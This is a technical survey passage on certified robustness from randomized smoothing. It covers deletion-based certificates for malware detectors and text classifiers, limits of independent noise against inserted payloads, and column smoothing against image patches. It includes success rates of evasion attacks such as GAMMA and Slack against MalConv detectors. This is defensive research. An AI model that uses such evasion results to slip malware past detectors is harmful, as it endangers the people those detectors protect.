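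Huang and colleagues use only deletion, yet their certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. For example, if an attacker inserts an R into CAT to make CART, every copy of CART that loses the R is also a possible copy of CAT. If the attacker changes the A to a U, CAT and CUT can both shrink to CT. The proof relies on nearby inputs producing the same copies often enough, and deletion ensures this for all three kinds of edit. Deletion also shortens the input, so the network runs faster. At 95% deletion, certifying the test set took about 65 hours on one graphics card, compared with 210 hours for blanking at the same rate.

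### The proof

Let $x$ be the original sequence, of length $n$, and $x'$ the attacked one, of length $n'$. Their longest common subsequence $z$ is the longest sequence that deletions can produce from both, and $\ell$ is its length. Write $p$ for $p_{\text{del}}$ and $\mu$ for the share of copies of $x$ that get the winning answer $A$. The proof has three steps:

1. A copy of $x$ contains only elements of $z$ if all $n - \ell$ other elements disappear, which happens with probability $p^{\,n-\ell}$. The remaining copies have total probability $1 - p^{\,n-\ell}$. Even if every one of them voted for $A$, the copies made only from $z$ must supply at least $\mu - 1 + p^{\,n-\ell}$ of its share.
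2. Each way of keeping part of $z$ produces the same copy from $x$ and from $x'$, so the base classifier gives the same answer. If the copy has $m$ elements, its probability is $p^{\,n-m}(1-p)^m$ starting from $x$ and $p^{\,n'-m}(1-p)^m$ starting from $x'$. The second is $p^{\,n'-n}$ times the first, whatever $m$ is.
3. The other copies of $x'$ contain content that the attacker added, and in the worst case none of them votes for $A$.

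The share of $A$ after the attack is therefore at least

$$p^{\,n'-n}\left(\mu - 1 + p^{\,n-\ell}\right).$$

If the attacker substitutes $r$ elements, the length does not change and at least $n - r$ elements are still common to both sequences. The bound becomes

$$\mu - 1 + p^{\,r}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that no other mixture of $r$ edits gives a lower value, so this bound holds for every sequence within edit distance $r$. With two classes, the certificate holds if $\mu - 1 + p^{\,r} \ge 1/2$.

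The proof does not use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, because edit-distance balls are too irregular for it, so a larger radius might be provable from the same vote. For substitutions alone, however, the bound is at least as strong as the one for blanking at the same rate and vote. In a 10,000-byte file at a rate of 99.5%, the probability that 100 overwritten bytes all disappear is 60.6% under deletion and 60.4% under blanking. The two methods differ more in training. Huang and colleagues found that MalConv learned more slowly from blanked files and reached a worse fit, and that deletion had higher certified accuracy at every radius.

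### When the attacker only adds content

The proof for insertion is much shorter. If an attacker adds $r$ bytes anywhere in the file, all of them are deleted with probability $p^{\,r}$, independently of what happens to the original bytes. The remaining bytes are then an ordinary random copy of the original, which gets the answer $A$ with probability $\mu$. The share of $A$ after the attack is therefore at least $\mu\, p^{\,r}$.

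This is never lower than the bound for arbitrary edits. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, with 90% of the vote for $A$, the bounds give these radii in a two-class problem:

| What the attacker may do to $x$ | Share of $A$ is at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Insert only | $\mu\, p^{\,r}$ | 117 bytes |
| Delete only | $1 - (1-\mu)/p^{\,r}$ | 321 bytes |
| Insert, delete and substitute | $\mu - 1 + p^{\,r}$ | 101 bytes |

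The edit distance in the corresponding table of the RS-Del paper counts the steps from the altered input back to $x$, so an attacker's insertion appears there as a deletion. The row for deletions therefore gives the 117 bytes, and the row for insertions gives the 321. Reading the insertion row as a clean file's protection against added content would overstate the radius almost threefold.

That row instead covers the case where the file may already have been attacked. If 90% of the file's copies get the answer $A$, removing any 321 bytes leaves the answer unchanged, so an attacker who made the file by inserting up to 321 bytes into another one has not changed the classification.

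### Results on malware

Huang and colleagues trained MalConv on files with most of their bytes deleted and tested it on Sleipnir2, a set of Windows programs with about 13,900 test files. They used 1,000 copies to choose each answer and 4,000 to certify it, with a 5% error probability, and tuned the detectors to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files:

| Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest radius possible |
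|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 |

The last column gives the radius for a unanimous vote, where the condition reduces to $p^{\,r} \ge 1/2$. The median file's radius is already almost that large, so a better network would barely increase it. Only a higher deletion rate can increase it much, but at 99.9% the network reads about ten bytes of a 10,000-byte file and accuracy drops by 15 points. Even a radius of 688 bytes is well short of the thousands of bytes that attackers commonly add.

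A detector can work with 0.5% of a file. Huang and colleagues suggest that the task may be easy on these data because some clues, such as file size and byte frequencies, remain after random deletion. The harmless Sleipnir2 files also all came from a single Windows 7 installation with about 300 added software packages. Deletion reduced accuracy far more on VTFeed, a set of files submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. A deletion rate of 99% lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%, with the same median radius of 68 bytes.

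Attackers gain little from making a harmless program look malicious, so a malware detector need not treat the two classes alike. Huang and colleagues therefore set the smoothed detector to label a file malicious when a share $\eta$ of its copies look malicious, with $\eta$ below one half. The certificate for a malicious file then holds while $\mu - 1 + p^{\,r} \ge \eta$. At 99.5% deletion, lowering $\eta$ from 50% to 5% raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 to 578 bytes and cut it for harmless files from 137 to 10. At $\eta = 1\%$ the radii were 582 bytes and 1 byte. Huang and colleagues adjusted the base classifier for each $\eta$ to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the detector missed about 7% of malicious files in every case.

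At $\eta = 0.5\%$, however, the median radius for malicious files fell to 506 bytes, although the largest possible radius rose to 1,057. The vote was no longer close enough to unanimous to certify the larger radii. The asymmetry also means that a harmless verdict comes with almost no certificate. The certificate covers the original malicious file, which the defender may never see.

Huang and colleagues also tried deleting whole machine instructions, which they identified with a disassembler, a tool that translates a program's bytes into instructions. With 99.5% of instructions deleted, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 instructions. An instruction can span several bytes, so this radius can cover a larger change to the file than a radius of 137 bytes. But the radius counts differences between the original and edited programs' lists of instructions, so an edit that makes the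 disassembler split the file differently could count as many changes.

### Certificates for text

In Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, the same approach extends to text and to more than two classes. The attack can now both lower the winner's share and raise the runner-up's. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for those shares, $r$ edits leave the winner with at least $\mu_A - 1 + p^{\,r}$ and the runner-up with at most $\mu_B + 1 - p^{\,r}$. The winner stays ahead as long as

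$$p^{\,r} \ge 1 - \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{2}.$$

The base classifier was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and the method deleted whole words. Huang and colleagues report the best of three deletion rates for each of five datasets:

| Task | Average length | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 words | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
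| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 words | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

Film reviews did worst, probably because a single word such as "not" can reverse a judgement. In such cases a larger radius may not be desirable, because a certificate for one edit means the classifier gives a review the same label with and without "not", and one of those labels may be wrong.

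CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK, which blanks words, on every dataset except the short news items. Huang and colleagues suggest that length is a useful clue in short texts, and blanking preserves it. RanMASK certifies only substitutions, so its guarantee does not cover a text with even one inserted word. In tests with actual attacks, CERT-ED did better in 38 of 50 settings. Its advantage was less consistent against attacks that insert or delete words, even though only its certificate covers them.

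A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. At 90%, a 1,000-word article keeps about 100 words, more than the classifier may need, while a 20-word message keeps two. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the rate depend on the number of words $n$:

$$\psi(n) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

Long texts then keep about $k$ words on average, whatever their length, and the minimum rate $p_{\min}$ lets short texts still get a certificate. With $p_{\min} = 90\%$ and $k = 22$, a 1,000-word text has a rate of 97.8%. A rate fixed at 97.8% would allow a radius of up to 31 words, compared with 6 words at 90%.

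The varying rate complicates the proof, much as a varying noise level does in Gaussian smoothing. An attacker who adds words also raises the deletion rate, so step 2 of the proof above no longer gives one ratio for all copies. The probability of a copy falls more if it has many words than if it has few, so the worst base classifier for a lengthened text is one that gave the answer $A$ mostly on the longer copies. The certifier assigns the votes for $A$ to the copies whose probability falls most, until they account for the known share, and computes how much of that share remains. Because the rate depends only on length, the certifier need not examine individual texts. For each $r$ it checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to $r$, and stops at the first $r$ that fails.

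Across four text datasets, AdaptDel and a version that tunes the deletion rate for each range of lengths had clean accuracy within about two points of the fixed-rate methods. They raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average. The number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only four or five more edited words, because each further edit in the CERT-ED results multiplies the number by several million.

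The gains were also uneven. On Yelp reviews, which the classifier rates from one to five stars, AdaptDel raised the mean certified radius from 0.75 to 0.99 words, but its clean accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 58.6% at a fixed rate and 69.3% without smoothing.

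## Why independent noise gives almost no guarantee against a block

RS-Del's certificates stopped at several hundred bytes because the probability of hiding a whole block falls exponentially with the block's size. The same is true of any method that hides each byte or pixel independently.

### From overlap to a limit on block size

The Gaussian and deletion proofs both need the random copies of the original input to overlap enough with those of the attacked input.

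In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that any additive noise must meet a condition of this kind. Suppose the noise protects every possible base classifier whenever the top class leads by more than $\delta$. Then no attack in the threat model can move the noise distribution by more than $\delta$ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The overlap is one minus this distance, so if $\delta$ is 0.8, the noise distributions with and without the attack must share at least 20% of their probability.

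An attacker who writes a block chooses every element of it. In the worst case, none of the payload's symbols occur in the original, so adding noise to the original can never produce a copy with a visible payload element. The two inputs then share only the copies in which the whole payload is missing. For blanking and deletion, the overlap is therefore the probability that the noise hides the entire block.

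If the noise hides each element independently with probability $p$, it hides all $r$ elements of the payload with probability $p^{\,r}$, the factor that appears in the RS-Del proof. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the overlap $p^{\,r}$ is 0.7% for a payload of 1,000 bytes and $2 \times 10^{-22}$ for 10,000 bytes.

As with RS-Del, even a unanimous vote gives a certificate only if $p^{\,r} \ge 1/2$. Write $q = 1 - p$ for the share of elements that stay visible. Since $\ln(1/p)$ is never smaller than $q$, the condition implies

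$$r\,q \le \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The product $rq$ is the average number of payload elements in a copy. A certificate can exist only if this average is at most 0.69, regardless of the payload's size. If the model is right on 90% of the copies of the original, the limit drops to 0.59 for added content and 0.51 for overwritten content.

The calculation does not depend on where the $r$ elements are. Independent noise hides 1,764 adjacent pixels exactly as often as 1,764 scattered ones, so knowing that the attacker can change only one square gives the defender no stronger guarantee than allowing for changes to any 1,764 pixels.

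### What stays visible

The noise that hides the payload also hides the rest of the input. In a file of $n$ bytes, an average copy can contain at most about $0.69\,n/r$ of them, so the limit depends only on the size of the payload relative to the file. For a file of 1,000,000 bytes and a unanimous vote, the limits are:

| Payload | Lowest deletion rate that allows a certificate | Bytes of the file in an average copy |
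|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 99.31% | 6,908 |
| 1,000 bytes | 99.931% | 693 |
| 10,000 bytes | 99.9931% | 69 |
| 100,000 bytes | 99.99931% | 7 |
| 1,000,000 bytes | 99.999931% | 0.7 |

The 69 bytes in the third row come from random places in the file. Only about one copy in 200 would contain two bytes that were adjacent in the original, so practically no instruction, text string or header field survives. The base classifier would have to recognize malware from a small sample of byte frequencies.

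The vote need not be unanimous if the copies are even shorter. With 20 visible bytes instead of 69, the overlap rises to 82%, and a certificate against added content needs the right answer on 61% of copies, but each answer is then made from only 20 bytes. In the Sleipnir2 tests by Huang and colleagues, a radius of 137 bytes was 0.0555% of the median file, which implies a median size of about 250,000 bytes. Their highest deletion rate left about 250 bytes of a file that size and reduced accuracy by 15 points. Certifying the same file against a 10,000-byte payload would mean leaving at most 17 bytes.

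The same calculation applies to photographs. A patch of 42 by 42 pixels covers 1,764 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A random choice of 19 pixels misses the patch 50.7% of the time, and a choice of 20 misses it 48.9% of the time, so a certificate against the patch allows at most 19 visible pixels. With the 1,000 visible pixels of Levine and Feizi's 2019 ImageNet classifier, the probability of missing the patch is about $2 \times 10^{-16}$.

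Higher resolution does not help if the patch grows with the image. A patch that covers 3.5% of the image limits the classifier to 19 visible pixels at any resolution. For a 5-by-5 patch on CIFAR-10 images, the limit is 27 of 1,024 pixels. When Levine and Feizi applied randomized ablation to such patches in 2020, its clean and certified accuracy were both well below those of a method they designed for patches.

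### The same patch under Gaussian noise

In a colour image, the 42-by-42 patch contains 5,292 values. If the attacker changes each one from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the L2 length of the change is $\sqrt{5292}$, about 73. A unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies certifies an L2 radius of at most $3.81\sigma$, so certifying against this patch would require $\sigma$ of about 19. The 2019 ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues used $\sigma$ of at most 1.

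With $\sigma = 19$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a single pixel carries almost no usable information. Averaging all 50,176 pixels would recover the picture's mean colour to within about 0.085, but little else. The figure of 73 is a worst case. Over a mid-grey region, no value can change by more than 0.5, so the required noise halves to about 9.5. At $\sigma = 1$, the largest possible radius covers full-range changes to 14 values, fewer than five colour pixels.

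Gaussian noise can certify with far less than 50% overlap, because every noisy image remains possible from either starting point. But the overlap still shrinks exponentially with the number of changed values, as it does for any noise that acts on the elements of an input independently. Let $P_i$ and $Q_i$ be the distributions of the noisy element $i$ before and after the attack. The overlap is the sum, over all possible copies, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds their geometric mean, so

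$$\text{overlap} \;\le\; \prod_i \sum_z \sqrt{P_i(z)\,Q_i(z)}.$$

For continuous noise, the inner sum becomes an integral. Each untouched element contributes a factor of 1, and each changed element contributes a factor below 1. For blanking, that factor is $p$. For Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ and a value that changes from 0 to 1, it is $e^{-1/8}$, about 0.88. Over 5,292 such values, the product is about $10^{-287}$.

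### A classifier that attains the bound

A simple example shows that the exponential bound does not come from a loose proof, so a better proof could not remove it. Suppose the base classifier answers "benign" whenever its copy contains a trigger symbol, and "malicious" otherwise.

Suppose the original file is malware and does not contain the trigger. The base classifier labels every noisy copy malicious, so $\mu = 1$. The attacker now inserts $r$ trigger symbols. The base classifier still labels a copy malicious only if the noise deletes all of them, which happens with probability $p^{\,r}$. This equals the RS-Del bound for added content, $\mu\,p^{\,r}$. At 99.5% deletion and $r = 1{,}000$, the base classifier labels 99.3% of the copies benign, and the smoothed classifier lets the file through. The same happens if the attacker overwrites $r$ elements with the trigger.

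A real program of a million bytes usually contains all 256 byte values, so no unused value can act as a trigger. The base classifier can instead count the rarest value. That value makes up at most 1/256 of the file, so at 99.5% deletion a copy contains at most 20 of these bytes on average. If the attacker adds 10,000 more, the average rises by 50. Suppose the classifier outputs "benign" when it counts more than 41 and "malicious" otherwise. If the rarest value makes up the full 1/256, fewer than two copies in a thousand fall on the wrong side of this threshold, before or after the attack, so the vote changes from almost unanimously malicious to almost unanimously benign.

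No proof that uses only the votes can certify a payload of this size at this deletion rate, because the votes in the example are nearly perfect and the attack still succeeds. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that, for randomized ablation, a larger certificate against substitutions would require more information about the base classifier or a different kind of noise.

Lowering $\eta$, the share of malicious votes at which the detector raises an alarm, helps only a little because the gain is logarithmic. The condition becomes $p^{\,r} \ge \eta$, and an average copy may contain up to $\ln(1/\eta)$ payload bytes, which is 3.0 at $\eta = 5\%$ and 5.3 at $\eta = 0.5\%$. For a 10,000-byte payload in a file of a million bytes, the number of visible bytes rises from 69 to 300 or 530.

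### A different limit: the number of pixels

In 2020, three papers showed another limit on smoothing, called the curse of dimensionality, for attackers who may change every pixel by at most $\epsilon$ (the L-infinity threat model). *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) credits two of them with first noting that the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the input grows. The two are *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) and *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020).

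The proof by Kumar and colleagues uses a base classifier that adds up all $d$ pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who adds $\epsilon$ to every pixel moves the total by $\epsilon d$. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves it by only about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because most of the noise cancels out. At a fixed noise level, the certifiable $\epsilon$ must therefore shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

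Blum and colleagues reach the same conclusion for noise of any shape, including noise that is correlated across pixels. If the noise protects every base classifier against L-infinity attacks, its variance on at least 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion to $d$. They conclude that dividing the Gaussian L2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$ gives almost the best possible L-infinity radius. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, so at $\sigma = 0.5$ the L-infinity radius is at most 1.25 brightness levels out of 255. A common benchmark lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 levels, which needs $\sigma$ of about 3.2.

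For noise drawn uniformly between $-b$ and $b$, Kumar and colleagues compute an overlap of $(1 - \epsilon/2b)^d$, which falls exponentially in $d$ just as $p^{\,r}$ in the block argument falls in $r$. But $d$ is the number of pixels in the whole image, since the attacker touches all of them, while $r$ is only the number of elements in the block. Adding untouched content to a file leaves $p^{\,r}$ unchanged and gives the base classifier more information, so a larger input helps the defender if the payload stays the same size.

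The two limits also differ in that better noise can avoid only the block limit. The theorem of Blum and colleagues covers every distribution of additive noise, so redesigning that noise cannot avoid the L-infinity limit. The block argument assumes independent noise, which has to hide the payload one element at a time. Noise that hides long runs of neighbouring elements can remove a 10,000-byte block in a single step.

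### Attacks on smoothed malware detectors

The trigger classifier shows that some base classifiers fail as badly as the bound allows, but a trained network may respond much less to a payload, so each detector has to be tested. In 2024, Gibert and colleagues compared four versions of MalConv on 500 malicious files of up to one megabyte each. One had no defense, and the others used blanking, random deletion, or a vote over separate 512-byte chunks of the file. The attacks added or overwrote content and optimized it with a genetic algorithm, which used the detector's confidence scores to improve a population of ten candidates over at most 50 steps.

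The table gives the percentage of malicious files that each version still detected. The figures in brackets are certified accuracy for chunk voting:

| Attack | Undefended | Blanking | Deletion | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Up to 10,000 bytes at the end and in unused gaps | 85.0 | 90.0 | 73.8 | 95.8 (95.4) |
| Shift: 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6 | 49.2 | 77.2 | 96.6 (96.6) |
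| GAMMA: ten sections from harmless programs | 26.2 | 24.2 | 91.8 | 96.2 (93.4) |
| Enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2 | 25.2 | 68.6 | 96.0 (90.4) |
| All combined | 33.0 | 25.0 | 66.0 | 85.2 (81.6) |

Chunk voting has a higher guaranteed figure against most of these attacks than the measured figure for either form of independent noise. Blanking gave hardly any protection against GAMMA, and deletion did worse than the undefended network against the first attack.

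The result is less consistent on other networks. With MalConvGCT, a later version of MalConv that also uses context from the whole file, blanking detected 97.0% of files under GAMMA and deletion detected 96.8%. Chunk voting with 2,048-byte chunks detected 93.0% and certified 84.4%. Using 512-byte chunks raised detection to 94.6%, still below blanking and deletion, and certification to 92.0%. Under the combined attack, the undefended MalConvGCT detected 81.0% of files, more than blanking (75.2%) or deletion (66.8%).

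The measured figures probably overstate the robustness of all the detectors. Undefended MalConv detected only 22.2% of files when the attack enlarged the gaps between sections, but 33.0% when the attack combined all the methods. With more ways to alter a file, a thorough search should do at least as well, so 50 steps were probably too few to find many of the attacks that would have worked. No attack within the stated threat model can push accuracy below the certified figures, however long the search.

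### The noise levels in the comparison

Gibert and colleagues blanked 20% of the bytes in one baseline and deleted 3% in the other, with a vote over 20 copies. They write that these rates follow the original papers. The 20% matches their own earlier work, but the RS-Del paper used deletion rates of 90% to 99.9%. Its attack tests deleted 97% of the bytes and kept 3%, so Gibert and colleagues may have confused the share kept with the share deleted.

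Both rates are far below one half, so neither baseline can certify even a single overwritten byte. In the shift attack, an average copy contained about 3,280 of the 4,096 payload bytes under blanking and 3,970 under deletion. The base classifier received most of the payload in every copy, so voting could do little to reduce its effect.

The comparison therefore shows that lightly randomized copies do not reliably stop these attacks, but it does not test RS-Del as designed. An average copy would contain about 120 of the 4,096 bytes at 97% deletion and about 20 at 99.5%. Both numbers are well above the limit of 0.69, so the certificate would not cover the attack at either rate, but the detector might have resisted it better.

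### RS-Del under attack at its own settings

Huang and colleagues attacked RS-Del at 97% deletion with 100 copies per vote. They used 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed, ran each attack five times per file and counted a success if any run escaped detection. In white-box attacks, the attacker can inspect the network and compute which changes would mislead it most. In black-box attacks, the attacker can only submit files and read the confidence scores. Lower success rates are better for the defender:

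| Attack | Median size of change | Sleipnir2: undefended | Sleipnir2: RS-Del | VTFeed: undefended | VTFeed: RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp, white-box (moves pieces of code) | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Slack, white-box (overwrites unused bytes) | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| HDOS, black-box (edits an old header) | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HField, black-box (edits header fields) | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
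| Disp, black-box | 17.2 KB | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| GAMMA, black-box | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues give one median size for Disp, which the table repeats. They report that four of the six attacks succeeded least often against RS-Del. One of those four results is a tie at zero, and two others are for attacks that rarely worked on the undefended network either. The white-box Disp attack is the only strong attack that RS-Del weakened on both datasets, and it still succeeded on more than half of the files.

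The Slack and GAMMA attacks gave opposite results on the two datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that these attacks change so much of the file that they obscure the signs of malware, much as spammers pad a message with innocent words. Payload size matters in such tests. When Gibert and colleagues limited the added sections relative to the size of the file, a detector with only 3% deletion still caught 91.8% of files under GAMMA.

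At 97% deletion the certified radius is at most 22 bytes. This is too small to cover the typical HDOS change of 58 bytes, though that attack never succeeded, even on the undefended network. It is also too small to cover GAMMA's two megabytes, and GAMMA beat RS-Del on at least half of the files in both datasets. A typical HField change is 17 bytes, so for a file with the full radius, such an attack was guaranteed to fail, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.

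Huang and colleagues also took files optimized against the undefended network and submitted them to RS-Del unchanged. Disp's success rate fell from 73.8% to 0.4% on Sleipnir2 and from 94.1% to zero on VTFeed, and Slack's fell to 3% or less on both. These payloads were tuned to one network, and random deletion destroyed the fine detail on which they relied. GAMMA's payload is bulk content from harmless programs, and its success rate did not fall, at 99.6% on Sleipnir2 and 100% on VTFeed. The direct attack on Sleipnir2 succeeded only 54.1% of the time, so it missed many files that an attacker could have disguised.

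## De-randomized smoothing: show one contiguous piece and count every vote

In 2020, Levine and Feizi replaced independent noise with structured ablation, which can hide a whole patch in one step. Each copy keeps one contiguous piece of the image and blanks the rest. A patch is also contiguous, so most pieces contain none of it. An image also has few enough pieces that the votes can be counted exactly.

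### Blocks and columns

The visible piece is a square of $s$ by $s$ pixels in block smoothing and a full-height vertical strip $s$ pixels wide in column smoothing. A piece can start at any pixel and wraps around at the edge, so an image $h$ pixels high and $w$ pixels wide has $hw$ blocks or $w$ columns. The base classifier labels every piece, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

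Suppose an attacker overwrites an $m$ by $m$ square whose left edge is at pixel column $i$. A strip that starts at position $a$ covers positions $a$ to $a+s-1$, so it touches the patch only if $a$ lies between $i-s+1$ and $i+m-1$. That range holds $m+s-1$ starting positions. For blocks, the same count applies in both directions. The vote budgets are therefore

$$\Delta_{\text{block}} = (m+s-1)^2, \qquad \Delta_{\text{column}} = m+s-1.$$

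Levine and Feizi illustrate the benefit of a contiguous block with an 8-by-8-pixel image, a 3-by-3 patch and four visible pixels. Four scattered pixels include at least one patch pixel with probability $1 - \binom{55}{4}/\binom{64}{4} \approx 0.463$. A 2-by-2 block touches the patch in 16 of its 64 positions, or with probability 0.25. Both kinds of copy show $4 \times 9/64 \approx 0.56$ patch pixels on average, but with blocks those pixels appear in fewer copies.

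The difference is far larger on a photograph. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used columns 25 pixels wide against a 42-by-42-pixel patch. In an image 224 pixels wide, the patch touches 66 of the 224 columns, or 29.5%, and each column shows 5,600 pixels. An average copy contains about 197 patch pixels, but 70% of the copies contain none. With independent noise, certifying against this patch allowed at most 19 visible pixels. If the 5,600 pixels were scattered at random, the chance of missing the patch would be below $10^{-92}$.

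The guarantee also weakens more slowly with patch size than it does under independent noise. Each extra pixel of patch width lets the patch affect only one more column, and extra height adds none. With 25-pixel columns, a unanimous vote can certify robustness to a patch up to 87 pixels wide.

### The theorem and its proof

Write $n_c(x)$ for the number of pieces of $x$ that the base classifier assigns to class $c$. A tie goes to the class with the lower number. The theorem of Levine and Feizi guarantees that the answer stays $c$ under every patch of the given size if, for every other class $c'$,

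$$n_c(x) \;\ge\; n_{c'}(x) + \mathbf{1}_{c>c'} + 2\Delta.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}_{c>c'}$ equals 1 if $c$ has the higher number and 0 otherwise.

A piece that misses the patch is the same before and after the attack, so it gets the same answer. At most $\Delta$ votes can change, so no class can gain or lose more than $\Delta$. After the attack, $c$ has at least $n_c(x) - \Delta$ votes and $c'$ has at most $n_{c'}(x) + \Delta$. The condition implies that $c$ still leads by at least $\mathbf{1}_{c>c'}$. If $c$ has the lower number, it wins a tie, so a lead of zero is enough. Otherwise, the lead is at least one vote.

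The factor of two is needed because changing one vote can subtract one from the winner's count and add one to its closest rival's. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five pieces and $\Delta = 2$. If all five pieces vote for "panda", the attacker can switch two of them to "cat", and panda still wins 3 to 2. If panda led cat 4 to 1, its lead of three would exceed $\Delta$, but switching two votes would make cat win 3 to 2.

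The $2\Delta$ rule assumes that every touched piece voted for the winner. A certifier can get a tighter bound by checking each patch position separately, using the actual votes. Suppose the winner leads by 120 votes and $\Delta = 66$, so the rule requires a lead of 132 and cannot certify the prediction. If at every position at least 16 of the 66 touched columns did not vote for the winner, the attacker can take at most 50 votes from the winner and add at most 66 to a rival. The lead shrinks by at most 116, so the prediction is certified.

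Some classifiers return their $k$ best guesses, as a shopping app does when it identifies a product from a photo. The certificate must guarantee that the right label stays among the $k$. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing the right label with each rival in turn overstates the attacker's power. In the paper's example, 17 pieces give 9 votes to panda, 4 to dog and 4 to cat, and a patch touches three of the panda pieces. Panda keeps 6 votes. Either dog or cat could rise to 7, so separate comparisons guarantee panda only a place in the top three. But the attacker controls only three votes and would need four to bring both rivals level with panda, so panda stays in the top two.

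Their method, CostCert, makes this calculation for every patch position. Against a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, its certified accuracy was as high as 57.3%, while the earlier method PatchGuard's was zero. With columns 19 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, such a patch touches 114 of the 224 columns, more than half, so no label can be certified for first place. But if the vote was unanimous, the right label keeps 110 votes. The attacker can lift one rival to 110 votes but not two, so the right label stays in the top two.

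### The gain from structure and the gain from exact counting

The improvement over scattered pixels has several sources, and the tests by Levine and Feizi allow us to separate them. The table gives the best certified accuracy that each method reached against a 5-by-5 patch on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, sampled vote | 7.6% | 13.3% |
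| Columns, sampled vote | 16.3% | 50.4% |
| Columns, every vote counted | 22.2% | 57.4% |
| Columns, every vote counted, with abstaining | 53.2% | 58.1% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from showing a column instead of scattered pixels. Exact counting adds another seven points and needs only 32 runs of the network per image, one for each column, while randomized ablation needs 10,000 to 100,000.

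Sampling error can explain very little of those seven points. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 columns, so the true vote share moves in steps of 3.1 percentage points, and 10,000 samples bound it to within about 0.7. The certification condition has a larger effect. The sampled method uses the majority condition of randomized ablation, which requires the winner to have at least 25 of the 32 votes when columns are 4 pixels wide ($\Delta = 8$). The exact count gives every class's votes without extra computation, so the certifier can use the winner's lead instead. A winner with 22 votes whose rivals have 5 each leads by 17, which is enough for a certificate.

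Abstaining matters most on the digits. Many strips of a digit image are entirely black, and a network forced to answer casts an arbitrary vote, usually for a wrong class. Levine and Feizi therefore let a piece vote for every class that the network scores above a threshold, such as 0.3, so a piece can cast several votes or none. The proof still holds because a single piece can change any class's count by at most one. Nearly every strip of a natural photograph contains some information, and abstaining added less than a point on CIFAR-10.

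### Which piece to show

A wider column is easier to classify but overlaps the patch more often. On CIFAR-10, 1-pixel columns gave 72.6% clean accuracy and 50.9% certified accuracy. Columns of 4 pixels gave 84.0% and 58.1%, and columns of 11 pixels gave 92.3% clean accuracy but 45.1% certified accuracy.

Columns did better than blocks on both datasets, by 58.1% to 56.1% on CIFAR-10 and by a wider margin on the digits. On the digits, the base classifier was much more accurate on columns than on blocks that showed slightly more pixels, so the number of visible pixels doesn't explain the difference. Rows did worse than columns on the digits, with 45.3% certified accuracy against 53.2%. Showing two columns at once, to provide evidence from separate parts of the digit, reduced certified accuracy to 39.2%.

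At the time, the only other certified defence against patches came from Chiang and colleagues, who used bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each part of a network can take under attack. Levine and Feizi compare test results, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset and patch | Bound propagation | Structured ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 by 5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
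| CIFAR-10, 5 by 5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42 by 42 | none | 13.9% (44.6%) |

Bound propagation certified more of the digits but had lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it was far behind, and it took 15.4 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 2.5 for structured ablation. Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### Vision transformers as base classifiers

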